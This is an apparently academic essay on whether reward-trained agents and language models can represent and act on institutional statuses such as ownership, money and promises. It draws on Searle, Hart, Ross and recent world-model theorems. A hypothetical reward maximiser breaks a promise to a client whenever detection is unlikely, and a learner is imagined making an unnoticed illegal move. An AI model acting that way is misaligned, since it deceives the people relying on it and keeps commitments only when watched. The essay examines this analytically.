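Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the current estimate for action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. With α at 0.1 and a partner who follows the rule, the value of using the land when first goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.38, and eventually approaches 2. If the learner keeps trying both actions, it ends up with four numbers:

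| State | Value of using | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |

The agent follows the rule by picking the higher value in each row. On the incentive view, it now knows everything there is to know about ownership in this game. We could give it an extra variable, "owner", which is true whenever the agent is first. The variable would repeat what the state already contains, and every value and choice would stay the same.

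The four numbers depend on the partner. Against someone who always uses the land, following the rule earns an average of 0.5, while always abstaining earns 1, so the learner will learn to stay away. Now suppose both players are learning, and the partner uses the land with probability *q* when second. Using it when first is then worth 2(1 − *q*), which beats abstaining only if *q* is below one half. Whichever habit becomes more common tends to reinforce itself. Two learners with separate values could settle on "first uses" or "second uses", but one could also end up always using the land while the other always gives way. In that case the order of arrival makes no difference, so they haven't learned anything like the property rule.

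Hindriks and Guala would deny that a learner with four numbers has an institution. They discuss a woodland butterfly, *Pararge aegeria*, whose males compete for patches of sunlight. The male already in the patch nearly always defeats the intruder after a brief skirmish, so the butterflies are also playing "use if first, abstain if second". To avoid crediting butterflies with property, Hindriks and Guala require the players to represent the equilibrium in symbols. The learner is more flexible than the butterfly, since new partners could teach it the opposite rule, but its table links each signal directly to the value of each action, with nothing in between that stands for ownership. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, however, they allow that imitation could sustain a convention without anyone formulating the rule. Their reduction therefore supports the incentive view of what a constitutive rule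 contains, but they are less consistent about what an agent needs to take part in an institution.

### Where does the right come from?

Searle objects to a step that comes before the word "owner" is introduced. The two strategies are commands: use the land if you are first, and do not use it if you are second. But an owner may leave the land unused. Hindriks and Guala then mention a *right* to exclusive use in their summary, which does not follow from the commands, and Searle accuses them of smuggling it in. He also thinks the comparison with traffic fails for promises. He drives on the right because everybody else does, but he would be obliged to keep his promise even if most people broke theirs, since on his account a promise gives him a reason that does not depend on his desires.

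He is correct about the missing step. The payoffs make it best for the first arrival to use the land, but they do not distinguish "may" from "must". Guala and Hindriks offer a partial repair. They treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and they represent a prohibition as a reduction, δ, in the payoff of a player who breaks the rule. The reduction might come from a fine, other people's resentment or a bad conscience. They use δ to change the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. If δ is large enough, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium too.

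The same device works in the land game. Suppose fighting gives each player 1.2 instead of 0. The second arrival now does better by fighting than by abstaining, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium, even though following it would give the players an average of 1.5, compared with 1.2 from constant fighting. If a penalty for using the land reduces a second arrival's payoff by more than 0.2, abstaining becomes the better choice again. A learner can learn from this penalty as easily as from any other reward.

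But a single number can fail to distinguish a right from a good opportunity. Suppose an owner's field floods, so using it is worth only 0.5. A trespasser on a dry field gains 1.2 but receives a penalty of 0.7, which also leaves 0.5. The learner then stores the same value for a permitted action and a forbidden one. It could separate the two cases only if floods and penalties varied independently during training and it had some way to track them separately.

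Hindriks and Guala could also answer that regulative rules already included rights. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* argues that deontic powers appear explicitly in regulative rules and only implicitly in constitutive ones. For example, "the first may use the land and the second may not" states these powers, whereas "the first is the owner" only implies them. Hindriks has since concluded that institutions can exist without any constitutive rules. In his view, an institution differs from an ordinary social practice because social norms govern it and give people deontic powers, even if the status has no name.

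This answers the charge of smuggling, but only by allowing the rules to contain more than payoffs. It is easy to remove the word "owner" but much harder to remove the right, which the reduction does not attempt. In *Understanding institutions*, their replies to Searle and five other critics, Hindriks and Guala (2015) see continuity between simple rules about who comes first and full institutions like property. But they want their account to be compatible with different theories of how people override selfish desires, so they leave open what gives a norm its force.

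### Money, property and promises as incentives

Smit and colleagues go further and try to explain institutions without irreducible rights. They replace Searle's "X counts as Y in C" with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X". On their account, a traffic light is a set of lights that drivers have an incentive to stop at when red and pass when green. The incentive has to come from human action or belief, so a falling rock that gives people a reason to move does not create an institution.

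Smit and colleagues explain money using an imagined island where Alex, Bob and Carol barter. They have cigarettes, but nobody smokes. One day Alex announces that he will sell three shirts for 20 cigarettes instead of a chicken, and that he will keep accepting cigarettes. If Bob and Carol believe him, they have a reason to accept cigarettes from each other, since they can spend them with Alex. This gives Alex more reason to accept them too. Cigarettes become money without any collective decision to count them as money. Alex could also have given the others a reason to acquire cigarettes by threatening to punish anyone who failed to hand one over at the end of each month. On this account, money is whatever people have an incentive to acquire for exchange rather than consumption, regardless of where the incentive comes from.

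"Exchange" is itself an institutional word, so it also needs a definition. In *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality*, Smit and colleagues define exchange as a transfer of ownership by mutual consent. Someone owns an object if and only if third parties have a disincentive to interfere with that person's use of it. Ownership transfers when third parties come to have a disincentive to interfere with someone else's use instead.

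This explains why the owner who leaves the land to the weeds still owns it. Other people would still suffer for interfering if she decided to plough. A learner therefore cannot find out who owns something from its own rewards for using it. It has to know how other people would fare if they interfered, which may take a lot of observation. Ownership also becomes a matter of degree. Smit and colleagues contrast a Danish farmer with a Zimbabwean one, whose hold on the farm they consider much less secure.

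They analyse promises as a way of giving oneself an incentive. People with no word for promising could still tell a friend, "I will go to the party. If I don't, you may think ill of me." The speaker then has more reason to go, because staying away would damage his reputation, and so his friend has more reason to rely on him. On this account, to promise is to express both an intention and a willingness to face a relatively severe sanction for not carrying it out.

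They build a company from these parts. Alex owns a bucket and agrees to pay Bob ten shells for carrying water, which Alex sells for 20. When Alex runs out of shells, Carol provides the ten shells for Bob's wages. In return, she receives one shell on each day the profit is high enough. If Alex cannot or will not continue, Carol gets the bucket but can claim nothing else. Alex now has a limited liability company, Bob is an employee, and Carol is an investor who receives a dividend, even though none of them knows these words.

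Smit and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their definition of ownership. If a selfish and powerful man named Jack washes up on an island and can stop anyone from interfering with whatever he wants to use, then he owns everything on it. Many people would say that Jack merely controls it. Smit and colleagues reply that this objection relies on a narrow legal sense of "own", while they want to explain what actually happens in a society. Traders on the Amsterdam exchange in the seventeenth century, for example, effectively owned financial contracts that the law did not yet recognise. That is a good reason to have a broad concept of ownership, but it doesn't show that we can do without the narrow one. A court that has to decide whether Jack must give something back needs a concept of ownership that allows for Jack not owning something he is strong enough to keep.

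### Is Searle's account circular?

Smit and colleagues turned to incentives partly because they think Searle's account is circular. If something is money because people collectively regard it as money, we still need to know what they regard it as. Searle explains money through buying, selling and owning, but these are institutional too, so the same question arises for each of them. He thinks this circularity is harmless, while Smit and colleagues think it leaves the content of the belief unexplained.

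In *Alone Together* (2015), William Butchard and Robert D'Amico defend Searle, arguing that the supposed flaws in his account rest on misunderstandings. *The Incentivized Action View of Institutional Facts and the Searlean View*, by Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, reports the details of their argument and answers them. According to this report, Butchard and D'Amico hold that "money" marks a point in a network of practices, and that people can grasp some points independently of the others. They add that "incentive" leads to a circle of its own, since we explain it by desires and beliefs. Smit and colleagues reply that desires and beliefs are about things outside the circle, and that philosophers have to explain them anyway. They also say that Butchard and D'Amico simply assert that people can grasp one institutional concept without the rest.

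The base and status rules suggest how people might do so. Someone becomes the "owner" of land by occupying it first, and that status keeps others from using it. If we can describe both the occupying and the keeping away in ordinary terms, the word has content that people can grasp without already having institutional concepts. A variable inside a learner could get its content from its triggers and consequences in the same way. But a word that we can explain like this is not irreducibly institutional, which is what Smit and colleagues wanted to show. The charge of circularity therefore counts against the claim that institutional concepts are irreducible, but not against the idea that agents have and use them.

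### Joint action and the meaning of "incentive"

Butchard and D'Amico's other objection is that incentives cannot account for joint actions, which people do together in a strict sense, and so cannot account for money or property either. If two people are walking together, for example, each has a reason not to wander off that strangers on the same path lack. Butchard and D'Amico also follow Searle in holding that people can make a line of stones a boundary by jointly intending it to be one, without any enforcement.

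Smit and colleagues answer that they never tried to reduce joint intentions to individual ones. They take no position on what joint intentions are, and claim only that institutions can exist without them. The line of stones is a boundary because people believe that they should not cross it. By "incentive" they mean any reason for action, whether selfish, altruistic or moral, so if walking together gives people a special reason to continue, they count that reason as an incentive.

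This reply protects their definitions, but it makes the view less useful to anyone who hopes that reward can teach an agent everything about institutions. The only incentive in a reinforcement learner's training is the numerical reward. If the boundary depends on a moral belief, calling that belief an incentive does not give it to the agent. The designer still has to put a matching penalty into the reward or hope that training produces something like the belief. Rejecting the reduction also does not commit anyone to mysterious entities. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, argue that Searle's account of normativity is both naturalist and realist.

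Smit and colleagues give a better argument for the learner in *Developing the Incentivized Action View*. Suppose a bookseller accepts only dollars because he wrongly believes that gold backs them. A customer who knows better still has a reason to pay in dollars. Likewise, if the police fine drivers because they believe that traffic lights have an irreducible institutional status, a driver without that belief still has a reason to stop at red. A learner that joins a society of believers could therefore get by without sharing their concepts, because their behaviour shapes its rewards. Researchers have begun to use reward-trained traders to test a separate question, whether a society made up entirely of such learners would keep its money in use.

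### Should the distinction be dropped?

If constitutive rules are regulative rules with names added, the distinction may not be worth keeping. In *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, Morin argues against keeping it. Morin says that all rules make new actions possible, not only constitutive ones. Without a highway code, people could drive on the right, but they could not obey the code by doing so or be fined for driving on the left.

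Morin also doesn't think that the form "X counts as Y in C" marks out a special kind of rule. "Drive on the right" is Searle's standard example of a regulative rule, but we can rewrite it as "driving on the left counts as an infraction". We can also rewrite the rule for the knight in chess as an instruction about how to move it. Most rules imply some status, even if it is only the status of offender. Morin argues that when a rule changes how people behave, it does so because it has spread through a population and people accept it, not because of its grammar. If he privately decides to call a key on his keyboard Jacqueline, his rule has the right form but no social effect.

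Morin argues against defining constitutive rules as those without which a practice would no longer be itself, because institutions change and so nobody can identify such rules with certainty. French jurists once believed that the kingdom would collapse without the Salic law, which kept women from the throne, although the kingdom had existed for centuries before anyone applied the law.

These are good arguments against sorting rules into two kinds by their wording or importance. But a visitor whose raised hand produces no vote still differs from a member who votes when the rules forbid it. We can describe both gestures in terms of status, calling the first "not a vote" and the second "an infraction", but the committee has to count the member's hand and ignore the visitor's.

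Morin's own experiment suggests that names do more than save effort. People read a story in which a mother teaches her son to make a dish with mustard, but he uses ketchup. They then rated, from zero to nine, whether he had truly made her dish. When the mother called it "the recipe", the average ratings were 2.75 and 2.92 in two versions of the story. When she called it "the Barratz", they fell to 2.34 and 1.63. The name added nothing to the instructions, but people judged the son's departure from them slightly more strictly. Morin takes this as evidence that people wrongly attribute essences to practices. It also means that two groups with equivalent rules might behave differently if only one has a word for the status.

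*In Defence of Constitutive Rules* (Roversi, 2021) defends the distinction on other grounds. People sometimes object to conduct that goes against the point of an institution, as when spectators complain that a football team is ruining the match by wasting time within the rules. Roversi argues that reducing institutions to non-institutional facts cannot explain why such objections are strongly normative, and that treating the difference between the two kinds of rule as merely linguistic cannot explain why the objections are about the institution's point. A reward learner could learn not to waste time if referees penalised time-wasting. But if they never did, its values would give it no reason to think anything was wrong.

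## The view that the learner must represent the status itself

The land game has one way of becoming an owner and one right that comes with it, so four numbers are enough for a learner. Real ownership can be acquired in many ways and carries many rights. On the representation view, reward can teach an agent about such a status only if the agent forms a reusable internal representation of it. The view combines legal theorists' explanations of what status words are useful for with computer scientists' proofs of what capable agents must have learned, though neither group combined them itself.

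### One word between many grounds and many consequences

Alf Ross's *Tû-tû* (Danish 1951, English 1957) describes an imaginary tribe in the South Pacific. A member becomes tû-tû by meeting his mother-in-law, killing a totem animal or eating food prepared for the chief. Anyone who is tû-tû must go through a purification ceremony. Suppose that being tû-tû also makes a person unfit for combat and for hunting. By Brożek's count in *On tû-tû* (2015), the tribe then has six rules that use the word. Without the word it would need nine, one for each pairing of a ground with a consequence.

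Ross thought that "ownership" works in the same way. People acquire things by purchase, inheritance, exchange or winning a bet, and an owner may use, sell, share, give away or destroy them. Linking these four grounds directly to these five consequences takes 4 × 5 = 20 rules, while going through "owner" takes 4 + 5 = 9. A new ground adds five rules to the direct system and a new consequence adds four, while either adds only one rule to the system that uses "owner". Such a word does not always reduce the number of rules, though. When purification was the only consequence, the tribe needed four rules with "tû-tû" and would have needed three without it.

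Hindriks and Guala treated this saving as a convenience for people who state rules. It could also reduce the experience a learner needs, as in the committee's change from raised hands to paper slips. If the law recognises a new way of acquiring land, a learner with an internal "owner" variable has to discover one new link by trial and error instead of five.

Brożek thinks that Ross underestimated such words, because they also help people to decide new cases. Suppose someone kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. No rule covers this, but the elders can see that it resembles both killing a totem animal and eating the chief's food, and they would probably declare the killer tû-tû. Legislators can likewise adapt the existing rules of ownership to intellectual property instead of starting from nothing. In both examples, the decision depends largely on the resemblance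 to earlier cases. The status word lets the elders or legislators apply all the usual consequences together once they accept that resemblance.

### New money under old rules

Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, apply similar reasoning to rules that change. If the rules about payment mention "money" and not particular pieces of paper, a legislature can introduce a new banknote without rewriting them. They compare this to data abstraction in programming, which lets a programmer change how a type of data works internally without rewriting the programs that use it.

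The main example compares two legal systems. One forbids entering a fenced field. The other has a constitutive rule that a fenced field counts as property, and it forbids trespassing on property. The same acts are violations in both. To open up fields near a river, the first system adds a permission to enter them, while the second adds a rule that a fenced field near a river is not property. Both systems still forbid the same acts.

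The two systems give different results when something else depends on the status. Suppose the first system also taxes fenced fields and the second taxes property. A fenced field by the river is then taxed in the first system but not in the second, because a permission removes only one consequence of fencing, while a loss of status removes all of them. Two learners could therefore behave identically when trespass was the only issue but differently once there was a tax.

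Constitutive rules make a system of rules larger. Boella and van der Torre say that whether they are worth adding depends on how many regulative rules share the same conditions and on how often the system changes. If fencing were the only way to acquire land, trespass were the only thing forbidden, and neither ever changed, the concept of "property" would not make the rules simpler. A learner trained in such a world would have little use for a representation of property.

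This argument is about people who write rules and can decide to introduce a word for a status. It shows that a stand-in for the status would often be useful to a learner, but not that training would produce one.

### What capable agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect training to produce at least some kind of model. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody built a model into it. An observer can work out from the agent's choices alone how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

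The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomising. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

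The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a raised arm leads to a bid with probability 0.8, because the auctioneer sometimes misses it. The agent has to raise its arm ten times. Before it starts, it presses one button to bet that at most *k* attempts will produce a bid, or another to bet that more than *k* will. An agent good at such goals will choose "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 7 and "at most *k*" from 8 onwards. The switch at 8 out of 10 reveals the probability of 0.8.

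In general, if *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

With *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that can handle 41 subgoals, and at most 0.05 for one that can handle 161. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals, although every agent failed completely at some goals.

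The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The learner in the land game could be such an agent, because each round lasts one step.

Even for agents that meet all the assumptions, the theorem is not enough to establish the representation view. The designer supplies the states. If the description of a state includes "bid", a capable agent must have learned how often a raised arm leads to a bid, but it did not have to come up with the idea of a bid. The theorem also does not show how the agent organises its knowledge, because twenty separate links between grounds and consequences can yield the same probabilities as nine links through "owner". And because it assumes that the probabilities never change, it does not cover a change in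 the law, when the nine links would help most.

Another gap, which Richens and colleagues point out, is that an agent can be optimal for all these goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables depends on the other. A raised arm and the bid it makes are simultaneous, so the agent may know that they go together without knowing that the bid depends on the arm.

### Statuses that the agent cannot see

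Many statuses, like the committee member's expired term, are not directly observable. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only fully observed environments and that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Two papers from 2026 address this question.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the state and may act at random. But the goals must be about the hidden states. "Become the owner of the field" would qualify, but "plough the field without anyone stopping you" would not. Cifuentes admits that the result is counterintuitive because it holds even if all states look alike, in which case an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random.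 If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies what an agent has to remember to achieve goals about its observations. Suppose two fields look alike, but the learner bought one yesterday and sold the other. If it starts to plough, people will leave it alone with probability 0.9 on the field it bought and 0.1 on the field it sold. Before ploughing, it has to bet on whether anyone will stop it. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on both fields, and it will win half the time on average. An agent that remembers which field it sold wins 90% of the time, so the forgetful agent falls short of the best possible result by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%. Nayebi proved a general version of this result, that an agent with a small enough average shortfall cannot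 treat two histories alike when they call for opposite and confident bets.

This strongly supports part of the representation view. An agent that does well must keep track of an invisible difference in status, at least where the difference affects what it will see. But the word "owner" doesn't only separate owners from non-owners. It also groups together people who bought, inherited or won their land. A learner could keep a separate memory for each of these histories, each with its own expectations, and still win every bet.

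Nayebi obtains the grouping by assuming that the agent's memory contains only the distinctions its confident bets require. All the ways of acquiring land that lead to the same bets then leave the agent in the same memory state, which functions as "owner". Any two such agents that do well enough on the same tests end up with memory states that differ only in their labels. A shortage of memory might push a learner to drop the unneeded distinctions, but good performance alone does not guarantee that it will.

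### What a model can leave out

A shortage of memory can also remove statuses. Many learning systems plan with a model of the environment, and use it to improve their estimates of how valuable each state is. If *v*(*s*) is the current estimate for state *s*, a Bellman update replaces it with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

new *v*(*s*) = expected value of [*r* + γ*v*(*s′*)]

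In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that a system with limited capacity should not try to predict everything. They call two models value equivalent if both produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value estimates. A simpler model can replace a more detailed one with no loss of performance if the two are value equivalent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task, and can outperform conventional models of the same capacity.

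Suppose a learner earns 3 from each harvest and expects to harvest every season, whether it owns the field or rents it for good. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, both states have a value of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which comes to 30. A model that merges "owner" and "tenant" into a single state gives the same updates as one that keeps them apart, so training only to predict reward and value doesn't teach the learner to separate them. The merged state is a reusable category, "may harvest here", but it doesn't capture legal ownership. If someone later offers 50 for the field, only an owner can accept, and the learner can't determine from the merged model whether it is one.

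This does not contradict the theorems about capable agents, because those agents face many goals. If selling had been among the training tasks, merging the two states would have reduced the learner's reward. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that what a model represents depends on what is useful for prediction and decisions. So the representation view is most plausible for agents with varied training, and even then only for the parts of a status that made a difference during training. If an owner has five rights and only two ever affected the reward, the learner may represent a status with only those two rights.

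### If the status word refers to nothing

Ross's conclusion seems to leave nothing for a learner to represent. He called "tû-tû" "a word devoid of any meaning whatever", and he thought the same of "ownership". As Brożek reconstructs the argument, the word could refer only to the grounds for being tû-tû or to the consequences. If being tû-tû means having done one of the three things, the rule that whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû means only that whoever has eaten the food has done one of the three things. If it means having to undergo purification, the rule that whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification means only that whoever must undergo purification must undergo it. And if the word means different things in the two rules, nobody can combine them to conclude that the person who ate the food needs purifying.

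Brożek objects that by this argument almost any word would refer to nothing. If mangoes are food and people must share food, then "food" links a ground (being a mango) to a consequence (having to be shared), just as "tû-tû" does. Yet nobody concludes that food doesn't exist. On Brożek's reading, Ross showed that one can consistently deny that ownership exists, but not that one must.

Hindriks has a different reply, which he takes from David Lewis's work on scientific terms such as "electron". A term's definition describes a role, and if something fills that role, the term refers to it. So a term can be defined in other words and still refer to something. Hindriks concludes that a status can exist even among people who have no concept of it.

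Hindriks's reply defends ownership against Ross, but it also weakens the representation view. If people can have property while thinking only about actions, rights and duties, then taking part in the institution doesn't strictly require a representation of ownership. Hindriks adds that keeping a whole network of such rules in mind without status terms seems practically impossible. But then people need a stand-in for the rules only because their memory and attention are limited, and a large enough learner might not need one.

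If Ross is right, a learner's "owner" variable would still connect four grounds to five consequences with nine links, and it would still help when the law changed. But there would be no further fact of ownership for the variable to match. Researchers could judge it only by checking whether each ground switches it on and whether switching it off removes all the consequences together. Ross's conclusion is a bigger problem for the idea of an agent that treats the status as a reason in itself, because on his account there is nothing between the grounds and the consequences for the agent to respect.

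## The view that reward cannot teach institutional facts

For Searle, unlike Ross, a status does give people something to respect. As with the paper he promised to write, people can act on an obligation against their desires, and as far as anyone knows, he says, no other animal can. Searle was writing about people, animals and economic theory, but his claims supply most of an argument about machines:

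1. Institutional facts carry deontic powers, such as rights and duties.
2. Deontic powers give agents reasons for acting that do not depend on what they want.
3. To take part in an institution, an agent must be able to act on such reasons.
4. A pure reward maximiser, which chooses every action for the reward it expects, has no such reasons.
5. So a pure reward maximiser can track institutional facts but cannot take part in institutions.

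The conclusion is about pure reward maximisers. To extend it to every agent trained by reward, a sceptic also has to show that such training produces pure reward maximisers.

### What a promise means to a maximiser

Searle criticizes the standard theory of rational choice, which holds that a rational agent does whatever best satisfies its desires. He says that on this theory, reason could never require people to do something that they don't want to do and that doesn't benefit them. In his view, its defenders have to treat keeping a promise as one more pleasure, like drinking beer.

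According to Searle, the desire to drink a beer is the reason for drinking it, but someone who has made a promise first recognises the obligation and may then form a desire to meet it. He compares this to belief. Someone who badly wants a claim to be false still has a reason to accept it if the evidence for it is overwhelming. He adds that many people recognise their obligations and remain unmoved by them.

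Suppose an agent has promised a client a report, and writing it would reduce the agent's reward by 2. If the agent breaks the promise, the client finds out with probability *p* and withdraws future work worth 10 in reward. An agent that maximises expected reward keeps the promise only if 10*p* is greater than 2, so it writes the report when *p* is 0.3 but not when *p* is 0.1. It made the same promise in both cases, so the promise itself gave it no reason to write the report.

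The designer could add a penalty of 3 for every broken promise, whether or not the client finds out. Breaking the promise now reduces the agent's reward by 3 + 10*p*, so the agent writes the report whatever *p* is. It would still break the promise if writing the report became burdensome enough, as most people would. It behaves like someone who gives promises a certain weight. Searle could reply that the promise matters to this agent only as a sign that a penalty will follow. If the agent learns that the designer has removed the penalty and then goes back to breaking promises whenever *p* is below 0.2, Searle's reply is correct.

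Rational choice theory may have more room for obligations than Searle allows. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, argues that game theory can describe people who regard the existence of a rule as a reason to follow it, even without sanctions. For example, dinner guests may feel some obligation to follow a rule about bringing wine, although many don't feel it strongly enough to bring a bottle. Hindriks draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people typically follow a new norm because of sanctions but later come to see it as legitimate, after which the sanctions hardly matter.

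If something similar can happen to a learner, penalties during training could produce an agent that keeps its promises even without penalties. The example suggests that reward could give an agent the kind of reason Searle describes. It doesn't refute the argument, because such an agent would no longer be a pure reward maximiser.

### The internal point of view

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related distinction between ways of looking at a rule. People take the internal point of view when they treat the rule as a standard for justifying their own behaviour and criticising other people's. An observer with a moderately external point of view reports that a group accepts the rule, without accepting it personally. An observer with an extremely external point of view sees only regularities in behaviour and makes predictions based on them.

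Hart applied this to the rules that let people make contracts, wills and marriages, as well as to rules that impose duties. Roversi connects these ideas with Searle's in *Constitutive Rules and the Internal Point of View*, an essay in *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018). He divides Hart's points of view among six characters:

| Character | Point of view | How the character treats a constitutive rule |
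|---|---|---|
| Committed practitioner | Internal | As a reason for acting, in light of the institution's purpose and values |
| Alienated technician | Internal | As a reason for acting, without asking what it is for |
| Bad man | Moderately external | As something to exploit, because other people accept it |
| Social theorist | Moderately external | As part of a description of what people accept |
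| Alien agent | Extremely external | Ignores it and acts on regularities in behaviour |
| Alien scientist | Extremely external | Ignores it and records regularities in behaviour |

The learner with four numbers in the land game is an alien agent. It has learned what usually follows from using the land, which is enough for its behaviour to conform to the rules. A reward maximiser that tracks who owns what because other people act on ownership is a "bad man", and it represents status. Acting on that status requires at least the attitude of the alienated technician.

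If the sceptical argument is sound, it therefore rules out only acting on the status. It can't rule out representing the status, because the bad man has to do that too. Roversi gives the example of the filibuster, in which members of a parliament follow all its procedures to stop a bill from passing. They may do this out of contempt for the parliament, but they still have to know its rules well.

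The bad man also raises a problem for the premise about taking part. If he is a member of parliament, his vote counts like anyone else's, and as Austin pointed out, a promise he intends to break is still a promise. So a reward maximiser can take part if that means performing acts that the institution recognises. It can't if taking part means acting on obligations as reasons in themselves, but then the conclusion adds little to the premise that it has no such reasons.

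The argument is stronger when applied to a whole population. The bad man can exploit the rules only because almost everyone else accepts them, and Hart thought that a legal system could not exist unless its officials took the internal point of view. Perhaps reward maximisers can join an institution that people sustain but could not sustain one by themselves. This claim is partly empirical, since researchers can put such agents together and see whether they sustain an institution.

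Roversi also argues that an institution involves more than its constitutive rules. He imagines teaching his daughter chess. She soon moves the pieces correctly but gets bored, because she doesn't see why she should move them. He has to explain that she should try to win. She then starts moving her knights three or four squares before the turn, since this almost gives her checkmate, and he has to explain that cheating is dishonest. The rules of chess define the conditions for winning, but they do not explain what winning means or why players shouldn't cheat.

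A reward for winning would give a learner the purpose that Adriana lacked at first. But it would give the learner no reason to avoid an illegal move that nobody noticed, just as it gives footballers no reason to avoid time-wasting that goes unpunished.

### Do institutions need such reasons?

Guala (2015), in *The Normativity of Institutions*, denies that institutions depend on this kind of obligation. His main example is apartheid, whose rules assigned people to racial groups and determined where they could live and which transport they could use. Some rules were informal. Nelson Mandela recalled, for example, that the black lawyers at his firm were expected to use different teacups from the white employees. Guala argues that black South Africans who conformed did so because they feared punishment, and that they had never joined any collective agreement to be bound by the rules.

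Guala distinguishes two senses in which behaviour can be normative. In the first, a community expects the behaviour and punishes people who depart from it. In the second, something like a pact or promise makes the behaviour binding. Apartheid was an institution, but it was normative only in the first sense. Searle has adjusted his account to allow for such cases, and now requires people to recognise an institution, which they can do even if they think it is a bad one.

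Apartheid is a good objection to the idea that a status always gives the people subject to it a reason independent of their desires, because fear of punishment was enough to make people conform. But those people could still act on obligations, and the officials who ran the system may have regarded its rules as binding. So apartheid doesn't show that an institution could exist among agents none of whom could act on obligations.

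Guala doubts that philosophers will find a single source of obligation. "You ought to slow down" might mean that you will otherwise pay a fine, make someone angry, lose your reputation or be expelled from the community. It might also mean that you would be contradicting yourself, that you would become a bad person if you caused an accident, or that you would feel guilty. He compares this variety to the way a predator can find its prey by sight, hearing or smell. He thinks institutions need something that keeps behaviour stable and predictable, and that different mechanisms can do this.

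A designer can easily turn fines and lost business into negative rewards, but it is much less clear how to do this for becoming a bad person. If Guala is right, an agent that responds only to fines and lost business can still support an institution as long as these losses are large and reliable enough. The sceptic's remaining worry is what the agent will do when they are too small or too unreliable.

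### Do language models track office and obligation?

Some sceptics think language models lack even a good representation of institutions. In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue that these models reproduce institutional language without tracking the roles and obligations behind it. When a judge says "I sentence you to ten years", the force of the words depends on the judge's authority. But a language model learns from a court ruling the same way it learns from a forum post about sentencing, by predicting the next piece of text. Ceresa and Ceresa think such a model may confuse the positions of a student who has been in a fight, a teacher who must document it and a principal who must decide the punishment.

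To test their view, they looked at the internal activity of three models. They gave each model 100 everyday scenes in two versions, asking the model to pretend to be, for example, a "communal" person in one and an "independent" person in the other. From the differences in activity, they calculated a direction running from "independent" to "communal". They then measured where the model's activity fell along that direction in 35 scenes without any such label. A score of 0 means "independent" and 1 means the civic alternative, such as "communal". For comparison, they measured honesty the same way.

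| Component | Word contrasted with "independent" | Llama 2 (13B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Communal | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose | Collaborative | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility | Obligated | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship | Accountable | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Honesty | (Separate test) | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

The low scores for role are weak evidence about offices. Ceresa and Ceresa deliberately kept institutional vocabulary out of the scenes, which involve things like a phone left on a bench or a recently widowed neighbour. A model that leans towards "independent" in these scenes may still know that a judge can pass sentence and a witness can't. Two of the three models also leaned strongly towards "accountable", which doesn't fit the claim that they fail to track accountability. All three are small models from 2023 and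 2024, and Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured representations, not behaviour.

Their explanation of the results also gives little support to the view that reward cannot teach institutional facts. They think honesty scored higher because developers had made it a target of alignment training, which includes reinforcement learning from people's preferences. They propose making civic roles a target too. If that worked, the deficit would come from what developers chose to reward, not from a limit on what reward can teach.

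### Can a chatbot make a promise?

If a company's chatbot writes "I promise you a refund by Friday", has anyone promised anything? Cousens raises this question about emails in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, because people can no longer be sure that a human wrote them.

The most careful discussion is about assertion. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that we should take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions, but they also find the objections weighty. One objection is that a speaker takes on a commitment, and this matters even more for promises. According to *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), a language system can't take responsibility for its commitments because it can't "suffer the consequences", so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility instead. On this view, the company owes the customer the refund.

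*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* replies that treating chatbots as proxies for someone else does not solve the problem. Speech acts create commitments between a particular speaker and listener, and in a chatbot's case responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots do not really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

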